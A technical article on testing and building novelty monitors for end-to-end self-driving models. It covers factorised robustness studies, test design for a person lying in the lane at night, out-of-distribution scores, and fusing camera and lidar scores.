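Suppose a monitor averages the novelty scores of all the patches in an image, and a normal patch scores 1. If a pedestrian raises one patch's score to 10, the average rises only to 1.08. If nightfall raises every patch's score to 1.2, the average also rises to 1.2. With a threshold of 1.1, this monitor would raise an alarm on an empty road at night but miss a pedestrian during the day. Testers who compared only empty roads by day with pedestrians at night would see the score go up and might conclude that the monitor worked.

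### The factorised robustness study

To avoid that mistake, testers can change one factor at a time. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, did this for models that output steering and throttle from camera images. They describe an environment by five factors:

- scene: rural or urban
- season: spring, summer, fall or winter
- weather: dry, rain or snow
- time: day or night
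- other road users: cars or animals

These values allow 96 combinations. Mallak and Maalouf trained most of their models on data from a dry summer day on rural roads with cars, then tested them in environments that differed from the training data in one, two or three factors. They ran the tests closed-loop in VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into scenes a model can steer through. An episode counted as a success if it ran for its full length of just under seven seconds without ending early, for example because the car left the road. The table gives the average fall in success compared with the training environment.

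| Change | Fall in success |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 28.6% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22.3% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81.0% |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 82.6% |

According to the study's abstract, the single changes that reduce performance most are the moves to urban roads and to night. The detailed results include two larger drops, 67.4% for night to day and 84.6% for fall to spring. The fall-to-spring figure is weak evidence about seasons, because the only fall-trained model that Mallak and Maalouf describe in their results was trained on a single recorded drive.

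The effects of the changes were not additive. Moving to an urban road at night reduced performance slightly less than either change alone, while combining a new season with a switch from day to night often reduced it drastically. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make edges easier to see in cities at night. That cannot be the whole explanation, because one of their models succeeded in 60.6% of episodes on dry urban roads by day but in 80.7% when it rained. VISTA builds its scenes from recorded drives, so each environment may have had different bends and traffic, and the dry daytime drive may have been harder. The rows that start from spring also depend on models trained on spring data, and a spring-trained model had the worst average when Mallak and Maalouf compared three training environments.

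Networks that used pretrained image features handled the changes much better. A network trained from scratch on the driving images succeeded in 63% of episodes after one change, 56% after two and 49% after three. When the same kind of network received its image features from BLIP-2, a large model pretrained on images and text, its success rate stayed between 88% and 90%. BLIP-2 took more than two seconds per frame, far too slow for a car, but a smaller pretrained model, DINO, averaged 84% at about 40 milliseconds per frame. A wheelchair that never appears in the driving recordings may therefore be partly familiar to a model whose vision encoder learned from other images.

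These results are more informative about direct-control models than those of most published experiments, because the models tested were of that kind, but no test included a pedestrian. Replacing cars with animals reduced performance only slightly, but a model can succeed in many of these short episodes just by keeping to the road, so this result does not show that unfamiliar pedestrians are a small problem. Testers can apply the same method to pedestrians by adding appearance, posture and behaviour as further factors. They should test important combinations directly instead of estimating their effects from single changes.

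### Finding rare cases and checking that they are rare

Public recordings contain few useful cases. nuScenes, for example, has separate labels for children and wheelchair users, but a single label for people who are sitting or lying down. Testers would have to look through those frames by hand, and most of the frames would probably show someone on a bench or a pavement.

In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) generates unfamiliar situations in simulation because staging them on real roads is often dangerous or infeasible. His work includes AnoVox, a benchmark for detecting anomalies with several kinds of sensor. The CARLA simulator also lets testers control the weather and the position of the sun. A benchmark's anomalies are unusual compared with its own normal data, which may be very different from the training data of the model an auditor wants to test.

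Developers often keep their driving models' training data secret, so auditors need other evidence that a situation is rare. The best evidence is a count from the developer. NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test data for two versions of its visibility failsafe, and requested ten randomly selected examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. An auditor could ask the same about the driving model, using the written specification as the search term. These counts are accurate only if the data are labelled accurately, and Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly.

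Without a count, an auditor can make a rough estimate from the amount of training data. Suppose a car encounters a person lying in the lane at night once in 10,000 hours. KE:SAI's 1,800 hours would have a 16% chance of containing at least one example, while the 80,000 hours behind Alpamayo 1 would contain about eight. A developer that searches its recordings for unusual clips could have many more examples than this estimate.

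The size of a company's fleet is a much poorer guide to which situations are familiar, because a car can pass something without recording it, and developers can leave a recording out of the training data. Tesla claimed in one post that its cars collectively drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". NHTSA has asked the company to justify the post.

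Poor driving does not prove that a case was rare. Bogdoll looked for errors by comparing two models that had learned the same task in different ways, and found that failures occurred most often in seemingly normal situations. An auditor who has only the model's behaviour to go on should label a case "presumed unfamiliar" and record the reasons.

### Example: a person lying in the lane at night

A specification for this case might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and a team would adjust them to its own car.

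| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Person | An adult or child whose torso rests on the road surface, moving or still, in any clothing; sitting, kneeling and crouching are separate cases |
| Position | At least part of the torso is in the lane the car will follow |
| Light | The sun is at least 6 degrees below the horizon; testers note whether street lights are on |
| Visibility | No fog, rain or glare, and no object hides more than half of the body |
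| Speed | 50 km/h, with dipped headlights |
| Scored distance | From 60 metres to 30 metres before the person |

The scored distance ends at 30 metres because a car at 50 km/h needs about that much room to stop, assuming one second of delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared. Testers should also note the first frame in which a human reviewer, told where to look, can find the body. If the reviewer cannot find it before the 30-metre mark, the camera did not capture enough for any monitor that relies on it, however good the software.

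The test set needs comparison scenes as well as the target case. For each location, testers would record or simulate six versions.

| Lane | Light | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Day | The normal score for this road |
| Empty | Night | The effect of darkness alone |
| Person lying | Day | The effect of the person in good light |
| Person lying | Night | The target case |
| Person standing | Night | Whether posture matters |
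| Flattened cardboard box | Night | Whether a harmless object also sets off the alarm |

If s is the average novelty score, the effect of the person at night is s(lying, night) − s(empty, night). Subtracting the same difference by day shows how darkness alters that effect:

[s(lying, night) − s(empty, night)] − [s(lying, day) − s(empty, day)]

A strongly negative result means that the person raises the monitor's score by day but raises it much less in the dark. If both night scores are high and nearly equal, the monitor is responding to the darkness.

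Sixty locations would be a reasonable minimum. If a monitor detects the person at all sixty, the testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such cases, provided the locations are a fair sample of the roads where the car will drive. Thirty frames from one street count as one location. The testers should choose the alarm threshold using other locations, or the measured detection rate will be too high.

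Most of the scenes would have to come from a simulator, but the team could repeat about ten on a closed track with a mannequin. If the empty road at night scores much higher in the simulator than on the track, the monitor is probably reacting to the simulated images themselves.

The specification describes the road, not the model's output, so the same test set works for planners and direct-control models. If a developer can show that its training data contained several hundred recordings that meet the specification, a low novelty score on the scene would no longer be a mistake, though the scene would remain an important safety test.

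## Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

A monitor needs a novelty score to flag unfamiliar inputs, such as a person lying in the lane. Before deployment, engineers build a compact description of the training data. On the road, the monitor calculates how badly each new input fits that description. The common scores use different descriptions, so they tend to miss different unfamiliar inputs.

### Reconstruction error

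An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. The compressing half is the encoder and the rebuilding half is the decoder. Engineers train it on the driving model's own training images, so it should rebuild ordinary streets well and unfamiliar ones badly. If x is an image W pixels wide and H high with C colour values per pixel, and x′ is the rebuilt version, the score is the average squared difference:

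d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) used this score in one of the earliest monitors for end-to-end driving. The monitor, SelfOracle, ran alongside three networks that steered a simulated car from camera images at up to 30 mph. The networks were trained in the simulator's default conditions, and the tests added darkness, rain, snow or fog. An alarm counted as a success only if it came at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

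The best version raised an alarm before 77% of these failures. It also raised false alarms in 4.6% of the harmless periods in familiar conditions and 11.9% of those in changed conditions. The paper's introduction reports the 77% together with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the detailed results do not support that combination. At a stricter threshold, false alarms in familiar conditions fell to 0.2% and detection fell to 56%.

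The driving networks output steering angles, so the experiment is closer to direct control than most later work. But it is now mainly of historical interest, because it varied only the light and weather and did not test whether the score would rise for an unusual pedestrian.

The score may miss small objects because it averages squared error over the whole image. In TransFuser's 704-by-160 image strip, a distant adult covers about 30 of 112,640 pixels. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, and the autoencoder leaves the adult out of the rebuilt image, making each of those pixels wrong by 0.5. The score rises by 0.00007, less than the 0.0001 it would rise if the brightness of the whole image were wrong by just 0.01. Someone in dark clothes on dark asphalt would add even less, because the pixels that replace them are nearly the right colour. An autoencoder may also rebuild an unfamiliar object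 accurately, such as a wheelchair, from edges and curves that it learned from bicycles.

Harmless details can raise the score too. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) monitored a simulated emergency-braking system. Their score rose during an ordinary drive as the car approached a speed-limit sign, because the autoencoder reconstructed the sign poorly.

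### Scores that need only an encoder

A variational autoencoder describes each image with a range of values instead of a single list. For each number j in the compressed description, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a spread σⱼ. Training pulls the means towards 0 and the spreads towards 1, while still requiring the decoder to rebuild the image. The standard measure of how far an image resists that pull, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can serve as a novelty score:

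KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

A number with mean 0 and spread 1 adds nothing to the score, and one with mean 3 and spread 1 adds 4.5. A simpler variant ignores the spreads and adds up the squared means. The car doesn't need the decoder, which saves memory and computation.

This score can be too low for a strange image. If the encoder extracts almost nothing from the image, its output may fall back to means near 0 and spreads near 1, which gives a lower score than an ordinary street. Engineers should therefore record the range of scores on training images and treat values below that range as suspicious too. The compressed description may also omit a distant pedestrian, since leaving one out adds only that 0.00007 to the autoencoder's error. The driving experiments described here offer no direct evidence on this score, because Stocco and Calzana, like Cai and Koutsoukos, ran the decoder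 and measured reconstruction error.

Deep support vector data description (deep SVDD) drops the rebuilding task altogether. Engineers choose a fixed point c and train a network φ to place every training image as close to it as possible. The score is the squared distance from that point:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

The network could satisfy its training objective by outputting c for every image, which would make the score useless. To prevent this, its designers leave out biases, the constants that a network normally adds in each layer.

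Cai and Koutsoukos tested deep SVDD and a variational autoencoder on a direct-control model supplied with the CARLA simulator. They painted black lines on the simulated road to steer the car off course. The lines caused a crash in 69 of 105 drives, and the monitors detected them in all 105. This is encouraging, but they report no false-alarm rate for that test, and bold lines across the road are easier to detect than a small figure beside the road.

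Deep SVDD is particularly weak at detecting unusual-looking people. Training rewards the network for ignoring whatever varies between training images, and pedestrians vary widely in clothing, build and posture. A network that has learned to ignore those differences may also place a person in a costume close to c.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance needs no network of its own. It uses statistics of numbers that some network already produces, such as the driving model's internal representation. Let z be the list of numbers for a new input, μ the average list over the training data, and S the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The distance is:

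D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)]

An invented example with two numbers shows what the matrix contributes. Suppose a monitor receives the height and width of each pedestrian in pixels. In the training data, the average pedestrian is 40 pixels tall and 16 wide, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. Height and width have a correlation of 0.8, because people look both taller and wider as the car approaches. The covariance between them is 0.8 × 10 × 4 = 32, so:

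- μ = (40, 16)
- S has the rows (100, 32) and (32, 16)
- the determinant of S is 100 × 16 − 32² = 576
- S⁻¹ has the rows (16, −32) and (−32, 100), all divided by 576

For a pedestrian who is h pixels taller and w pixels wider than average, multiplying this out gives D² = (16h² − 64hw + 100w²) / 576.

| Pedestrian | Height and width | Difference from average | D² | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking near the car | 55, 22 | +15, +6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
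| Person crouching | 25, 22 | −15, +6 | 22.5 | 4.7 |
| Child near the car | 30, 12 | −10, −4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The walking adult and the crouching person are both about 16 pixels from the average in straight-line distance. The Mahalanobis distance is three times as large for the crouching person, because training pedestrians are rarely short and wide at once. If heights and widths followed a two-dimensional bell curve exactly, about 29% of training pedestrians would have a larger Mahalanobis distance than the walking adult, but only about 1 in 77,000 would have a larger one than the crouching person.

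The child scores lowest of the three. A child near the car can appear the same size in the image as an adult farther away, and this monitor does not receive the distance. The score would be the same even if the training data contained no children.

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) applied the distance to networks that assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road or person. They fitted a separate mean and covariance matrix for each class, using up to a million correctly classified pixels, then measured how far each new pixel's output lay from its predicted class. Rejecting the most distant pixels greatly reduced errors but left parts of the image unclassified.

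A direct-control model has no such classes. Engineers could fit one distribution to all its training data, or one for each navigation command. A single distribution works badly when the data form separate groups. If half the training frames come from bright days and half from nights, the average lies between the two groups, where there may be hardly any frames. A frame showing a child at dusk could then be close to the average and get a very low unfamiliarity score.

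### Mixtures and nearest neighbours

A Gaussian mixture handles separate groups by combining K bell curves, each with its own weight πₖ, mean μₖ and covariance Sₖ. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the mixture gives the input:

s(z) = −log Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Sₖ)

Day and night can now each have their own curve, and dusk scores high if it falls between them. One method in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) uses 32 to 64 curves. It puts all the features on the same scale, then uses principal component analysis to keep only the 128 directions in which the training data vary most.

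Reducing the number of feature dimensions makes the mixture easier to fit, but it can remove evidence of novelty. For example, principal component analysis may discard a combination of features that stays almost constant throughout the training data, even if it jumps when a wheelchair appears. Engineers who use this method should also measure how much of each new input lies outside the directions they kept.

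Nearest-neighbour scoring makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It finds the k training examples closest to the new input and adds up their distances:

s(z) = ‖z − z₁‖ + … + ‖z − zₖ‖

A k-nearest-neighbor detector will fail to flag some unfamiliar pedestrians because recordings contain many near-duplicate frames. Suppose k is 10 and the training data include one encounter with a wheelchair user, recorded for two seconds at ten frames per second. Those 20 frames are enough to make a similar wheelchair user look familiar, although the driving model may have learned very little from a single encounter. Keeping only one frame from each encounter would help.

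The table lists estimates of what each score requires on the car. The last three rows are calculated assuming a z of 512 four-byte numbers, and don't include the network that produces z.

| Score | What the car stores | Work for each frame |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Encoder and decoder | Run both |
| Distance in a variational autoencoder | Encoder | Run it once |
| Deep SVDD | One network and the point c | Run it once |
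| Mahalanobis distance | One mean and one covariance matrix, about 1 MB | Multiply by a 512-by-512 matrix |
| Gaussian mixture, 64 curves without correlations | Weights, means and variances, about 0.3 MB | Compare with 64 curves |
| Nearest neighbours, one frame per second from 1,800 hours | About 6.5 million examples, 13 GB | Search all of them, or an index |

Nearest-neighbour search is impractical on raw images. Cai and Koutsoukos needed about two seconds to compare one image with 8,160 others. Compressed features and a good search index would make the method much faster.

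### Choosing what to measure

All these formulas can work on raw pixels, on the driving model's internal representation, or on the output of a separate vision model. This choice can matter more than the choice of formula.

Raw pixels contain everything the camera recorded, including details that a network might discard, such as a pedestrian. They also contain cloud patterns, shop signs and shadows, most of which are irrelevant to driving. Scores based on pixels therefore respond strongly to changes that a driving model may handle well.

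The internal representation is cheap to use because the driving model has already computed it. It may also leave out the clouds and shop signs, which would reduce false alarms. But anything the network leaves out is lost to the monitor as well. Suppose training never gave the network a reason to distinguish a person lying on the road from a patch of fresh tar. If φ(x) is the network's internal representation of an image x, it may produce almost the same numbers for both:

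φ(person) ≈ φ(tar)

If the network computes the same list of numbers for a familiar scene and an unfamiliar one, a monitor that uses only that list must give both scenes the same score, whatever its formula. A low score can therefore mean either that the scene is familiar or that the network has discarded whatever was unfamiliar about it. The second case is more dangerous because the driving model is then likely to continue as if the road were clear.

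Yang and colleagues found that removing a pedestrian barely changed the planners' paths, which suggests that this danger is real. The result does not prove that the planners' internal representations lacked the pedestrian, because the planners may have encoded the pedestrian without using that information later. However, Advani and colleagues found that in VAD, novelty in the internal camera features predicted planning errors no better than chance.

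A separate vision model can avoid this problem if its training was broader. A vision foundation model is a large network trained on a huge variety of images, often with text. It has probably learned to distinguish wheelchairs from bicycles even if the driving data contain neither. Engineers run the driving model's training images through it and fit a novelty score to the resulting features, so the score still measures how unfamiliar an input is to the driving model. However, the car then has to run a second large network, which can also fail to distinguish some things.

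Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, using the foundation models CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO. They treated the training images of Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes, as familiar data and checked whether each score could separate other Cityscapes images from several unfamiliar sets. One of these sets, Lost and Found, shows real hazards on the road, and another contains street scenes with artificially inserted objects.

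Their most successful score used a normalising flow. This is a reversible function g, learned from the training data, that turns feature lists into simple bell-curve noise. The density of a new feature list f is:

p(f) = N(g(f); 0, I) × |det J|

J is the matrix of g's partial derivatives, and its determinant corrects for how g stretches or squeezes the space around f. The table gives the AUROC for this score and three alternatives. Two of them measured a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The third applied a flow to a network with the same design as the foundation model's but trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

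| Unfamiliar images | Segmentation network, nearest neighbours | Segmentation network, gradients | ImageNet network, flow | Grounding DINO, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real road hazards | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Inserted objects | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Artificial fog | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Artificial rain | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The gradient method was excellent on fog and rain but worse than guessing on inserted objects, so good results on weather are weak evidence that a method will detect an unusual pedestrian. The last two columns are the fairest test of broader training because the design and the scoring method are the same. When Keser and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of familiar images, Grounding DINO's score missed 2% of the images with inserted objects, and the ImageNet network's missed 53%. For real hazards, they missed 16% and 44%, respectively.

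Detection also depended on the formula used to measure unfamiliarity. With the same Grounding DINO features, the AUROC on inserted objects was 0.61 for similarity to the average training image, 0.76 for a Gaussian mixture and 0.99 for the flow, so the simpler formulas failed to extract evidence that the features contained.

The 0.99 is probably higher than the method would reach in new situations. It is the best result among many combinations of model and formula, and a developer would have needed unfamiliar test examples to pick that combination. A smaller version of Grounding DINO with the same kind of flow reached 0.91. An image editor also inserted the objects, and the score may have responded partly to traces of the editing. The images of real hazards have no such traces, but they come from separate recordings that may differ from Cityscapes in other ways.

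The study covers only perception and includes no end-to-end driving model. Keser and colleagues did check whether the score predicted segmentation mistakes. On street scenes from India, a segmentation network's average overlap with the correct regions rose from 43.6% to 49.4% when they kept only the quarter of images most like Cityscapes. The improvement is modest, given that it required rejecting three-quarters of the images.

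The score also responded to both objects and weather. It missed only 2% of real night images, which is impressive for a measure of novelty. But if a driving model had been trained only on daytime data, this monitor would raise an alarm on nearly every street at night, whether or not there was a hazard such as a person lying in the lane.

### Routing entropy

Some networks offer a signal that requires no stored description of the training data. A mixture-of-experts network contains several small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each input. The router gives expert i a score lᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

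pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Lee, Shin and Park (2026), in *Unseen Data Detection using Routing Entropy in Mixture-of-Experts for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose that the router will spread its probabilities more evenly when an input is unfamiliar. They measure the spread with entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With eight experts, H is about 0.52 if one expert has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally. Its maximum is 2.08, when all eight are equally likely.

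They added a layer with eight experts to Mask2Former, a segmentation network, and let the router use the best two each time. They trained the network on 20,000 simulated daytime images, then compared routing entropy with output entropy, which applies the same formula to the network's final class probabilities. The table shows the AUROC for each and for their sum.

| Unfamiliar images | Routing entropy | Output entropy | Sum |
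|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.984 | 0.860 | 0.995 |
| Heavy fog | 0.792 | 0.956 | 0.936 |
| Blur | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.891 |
| Random black pixels | 0.932 | 0.724 | 0.960 |
| Real photographs | 0.996 | 0.897 | 1.000 |

On blurred images, the routing score and output entropy were each mediocre, but their sum was clearly better, which suggests that they respond to different images. In fog, the routing score was the weaker of the two, and the sum did worse than output entropy alone. Lee and colleagues do not explain why the routing score was weak in fog.

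The test included no unfamiliar pedestrians, and the researchers averaged the routing scores into one number per image, which could hide the effect of a pedestrian who appears small in the image. A router might also send a person in a costume to the expert that handles people with high confidence. Developers could add the method with little work to a direct-control model that already has a router, but they would have to change and retrain other models.

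### Keeping the background from drowning out a pedestrian

One way to make a small pedestrian count for more is to weight the image by what influences the driving model. Cai and Koutsoukos did this with saliency maps. If s(h, w) is the influence of the pixel in row h and column w, the weighted reconstruction error is:

α = (1 / HWC) Σ s(h, w) × (x − x′)²

Each map is scaled so that its weights add up to the same total. In the unweighted score, the distant adult's 30 pixels receive about 0.03% of the total weight. If the driving model relies heavily on those pixels, the map might give them 20%, and an error there would dominate the score.

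In the emergency-braking test, the researchers gradually increased the rain and measured how long the monitor took to raise an alarm once the rain exceeded the training range. With one group of settings, adding the saliency map reduced false alarms from two to one in 108 ordinary drives but increased the average delay from 17.9 frames to 22.3, a difference of about 0.2 seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos consider the later alarm appropriate because the rain hardly affected the braking system's distance estimates at first.

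The weighting fails when the driving model ignores the pedestrian, because the map then gives those 30 pixels almost no weight and the monitor misses the pedestrian too. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) describes a driving network that produces its own attention maps, and includes scenes in which the network appears to pay too little attention to important cues. It also acknowledges that the maps may sometimes fail to explain the network's behaviour correctly, so a pedestrian's pixels could get little weight even if the network did respond to the pedestrian.

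Henriksson and colleagues describe a later monitor by Stocco that scores the attention map itself and treats an unusual map as a sign of unexpected conditions. The monitor could catch a driving model that suddenly relies on the sky. It would not detect that the model had ignored a pedestrian if the map looked just like one for an empty road.

Scoring each region of the image separately avoids relying on the driving model's attention. In the earlier example, the average was misleading because a pedestrian raised only one patch from 1 to 10, while nightfall raised every patch to 1.2. The maximum ranks the scenes correctly, at 10 for the pedestrian by day and 1.2 for the empty road at night. Subtracting the median patch score from the maximum works even better because it removes the increase that darkness causes in every patch, leaving 9 for the pedestrian and 0 for the empty road.

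Using the maximum patch score raises the false-alarm rate, because any patch can trigger an alarm. With TransFuser's 110 image patches and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per patch, about 10% of harmless frames would contain at least one alarm if the patches were independent. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but the threshold for each patch still has to be strict. The monitor also has to read the patches before TransFuser reduces them to its final 512 numbers, which no longer correspond to specific parts of the image.

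Instead of square patches, Henriksson and colleagues score single pixels, and Bogdoll has worked on a method that scores masks, which outline separate objects or surfaces. A mask around a whole person could combine evidence that a grid would split across several patches.

Some evidence suggests that keeping regions separate helps, though it comes from lane mapping. Advani and colleagues used novelty to predict when LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from seven cameras, would misplace them by more than half a metre on average. Features averaged over the whole images gave an AUROC of 0.636. Treating each camera separately and keeping only the lower half of its image, where most of the road appears, raised it to 0.679. Using LaneSegNet's internal bird's-eye view of the scene, divided into quarters, gave 0.729. The cropping would need checking before use in a pedestrian monitor, because a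 distant person stands near the horizon and may fall partly or wholly in the discarded half.

A monitor also needs a score for the whole scene, to detect a crowd on a motorway, and some memory of earlier frames, to detect a running child. Stocco and Calzana tried a version of SelfOracle that predicted each frame from the preceding ones and measured the error, which could in principle detect unexpected movement. It ranked dangerous periods almost as well as the best version, with an AUROC of 0.915 against 0.924, but with its chosen threshold it raised an alarm before only 10% of failures. That test again involved weather and darkness, and the error was averaged over the whole image. To detect a running child, engineers would have to calculate the error separately for each region of the image.

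## Using several sensors in the monitor

Many driving models use other sensors besides cameras. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, and radar measures how fast objects are approaching or receding. *Probabilistic End-to-End Vehicle Navigation in Complex Dynamic Environments with Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early model that converts data from all three sensors into steering, throttle and brake commands. In simulated traffic, including storms and near-total darkness, it completed 72% to 88% of its drives without a collision. A camera-only model with the same route information completed 5% to 61%, though the two models also differed in other ways.

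Extra sensors give a monitor more evidence, but they also create a new kind of unfamiliar input. A camera image and a lidar scan can each look ordinary even though the training data never contained that combination.

### Three designs

| Design | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One score per sensor | Strange data from one sensor, and which sensor it came from | Ordinary data that do not fit together |
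| One score on the fused representation | Unusual combinations | Anything the model lost during fusion |
| Agreement check | An object that one sensor shows and another does not | Anything that all the sensors miss |

The first design needs a good novelty score for each sensor, and research on lidar lags behind research on cameras. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) attributes this mainly to a shortage of varied real-world datasets. Engineers must also compute each score from data that has not yet been combined with another sensor's. In TransFuser, for example, the later layers of the camera encoder already contain lidar data. Cai and colleagues' model combines data even earlier, drawing the lidar and radar data into one image before the network receives them.

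An out-of-distribution score computed from fused features depends on how the model combines its sensors. TransFuser adds its camera and lidar feature vectors element by element. If the camera encoder outputs 3 and the lidar encoder outputs 1, the sum is 4, the same as when both output 2, so the sum doesn't show the mismatch. Joining the vectors end to end keeps both values. Suppose a camera feature and a lidar feature have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. Their Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 when both are two standard deviations above average, but 8.9 when one is two standard deviations above and the other is two below.

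*Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses such mismatches as training material. The method swaps randomly chosen numbers between the camera and lidar lists and trains a network to be uncertain about the result. It beat earlier ways of making artificial outliers in most of the paper's tests. But those tests covered labelling lidar points and recognising actions in video, and on two of the driving datasets the "unknown" objects were ordinary vehicles whose labels the researchers had withheld.

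An agreement check needs two separate estimates of the same thing, such as where the nearby objects are. For a direct-control model, engineers could train one small network to brake from camera data and another to brake from lidar data, then compare their commands. However, the networks might agree only because both had learned to copy the car's current speed.

### Putting scores on a common scale

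Suppose the camera score is a reconstruction error, normally about 0.002, and the lidar score is a Mahalanobis distance, normally about 14. If a monitor added the two scores, a tenfold rise in the camera score would change the total by about 0.1%.

Lou, Song and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem with uncertainty estimates from camera and lidar detectors in *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. The camera detector outputs box corners in an image, while the lidar detector outputs positions, sizes and angles in space, so their uncertainties differed by orders of magnitude. Dense fog also sharply raised the camera's uncertainty about the position of false detections, but slightly lowered the lidar's. Feeding the uncertainties straight into the fusion step gave a precision of 85.8% on the easiest cars during an attack on the camera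 images, compared with 87.8% for a system that ignored uncertainty.

Dividing each score by its normal average removes the difference in units, but one score may still react more strongly than the other. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, tried this in a model related to TransFuser that estimates how unreliable each part of its sensor data is. Total signal loss raised the lidar score to 58 times its normal value and the camera score to 38 times. When the researchers damaged both sensors equally, the model relied less on the lidar and more on the camera.

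Ranks avoid both problems. Engineers run the monitor on n frames of normal driving that they kept out of its training, and store the scores. For a new score s, the rank is:

p = (1 + number of stored scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

A rank of 0.01 means that about 1% of normal frames have a score at least as high, whatever the sensor or formula. Rescaling the scores does not change their ranks, as long as their order stays the same.

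A frame's rank depends on which normal frames it is compared with. If only 2% of them come from night drives, almost every night frame may get a low camera rank. Ranking night frames only against other night frames fixes this, but the ranks then no longer reflect that the driving model was trained on little night driving. Ranking also doesn't help when a score moves in the wrong direction, as the lidar's uncertainty did in fog.

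### Example: dark clothes on an unlit road

A pedestrian in dark clothes stands in the lane 25 metres ahead, on a road without street lights. The monitor computes three scores and stores 9,999 values of each from normal night driving. For the agreement check, a camera network and a lidar network each estimate the probability that something is standing in the lane within 40 metres. The lidar network outputs 0.94 and the camera network 0.03, a difference of 0.91. All the numbers in this example are invented.

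| Score | Value now | Stored scores at least as high | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar novelty | 14.2 | 4,099 | 0.41 |
| Camera novelty | 0.0021 | 6,199 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement | 0.91 | 29 | 0.003 |

When a person looks dark against a dark road, the lidar and camera scores are both ordinary, and only the disagreement between the two sensors is unusual. The lidar detects a person's shape, which is common in the training data, while the camera image looks like more dark road.

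Averaging the three ranks gives 0.34, which would hide the problem. The monitor should instead use the smallest rank and multiply it by three, because three scores have three chances to be unusual by accident. The result is 0.009, so fewer than 1% of normal night frames would score this low.

Real sensors give conflicting results much more often than this example might suggest. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes recordings and checked which labelled objects each one found.

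| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, all distances | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| All types, under 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| All types, 10 to 30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% |

About a third of the pedestrians were found by only one detector, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every mismatch would do so constantly in a city. Many of these mismatches are probably small position errors. The study required a detector's box to overlap the true one by 30%. A pedestrian's box 70 centimetres square fails this test if it is off by about 40 centimetres. A practical check would tolerate such errors and cover only the space the car is about to enter.

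### Faulty sensor or unfamiliar scene

Mud on a lens and a man carrying a mattress can both raise the camera's novelty score. If the lens is muddy, the car should rely on its other sensors until the lens is cleaned. If the camera has picked up the man, the car should slow down and give him room, and ignoring the camera would make matters worse.

| Sign | Dirty or faulty sensor | Unfamiliar object |
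|---|---|---|
| Position in the sensor's view | Stays in place as the car moves | Shifts and grows as the car approaches |
| Other sensors | Usually normal | Often show something in the same place |
| Duration | Until someone cleans or repairs the sensor | Until the car has passed |

The pattern of disagreement between sensors also helps identify its cause. A mismatch on nearly every object suggests a timing or alignment fault, while a mismatch on only one suggests that something about that object is the cause. For example, if the camera's clock runs a tenth of a second behind the lidar's and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the positions the two sensors give for each stationary object will differ by 1.4 metres.

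A working sensor can also produce data of little use, as when a camera faces a low sun. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes a watchdog, which checks that a sensor is physically functioning, from a monitor, which checks whether its data are useful.

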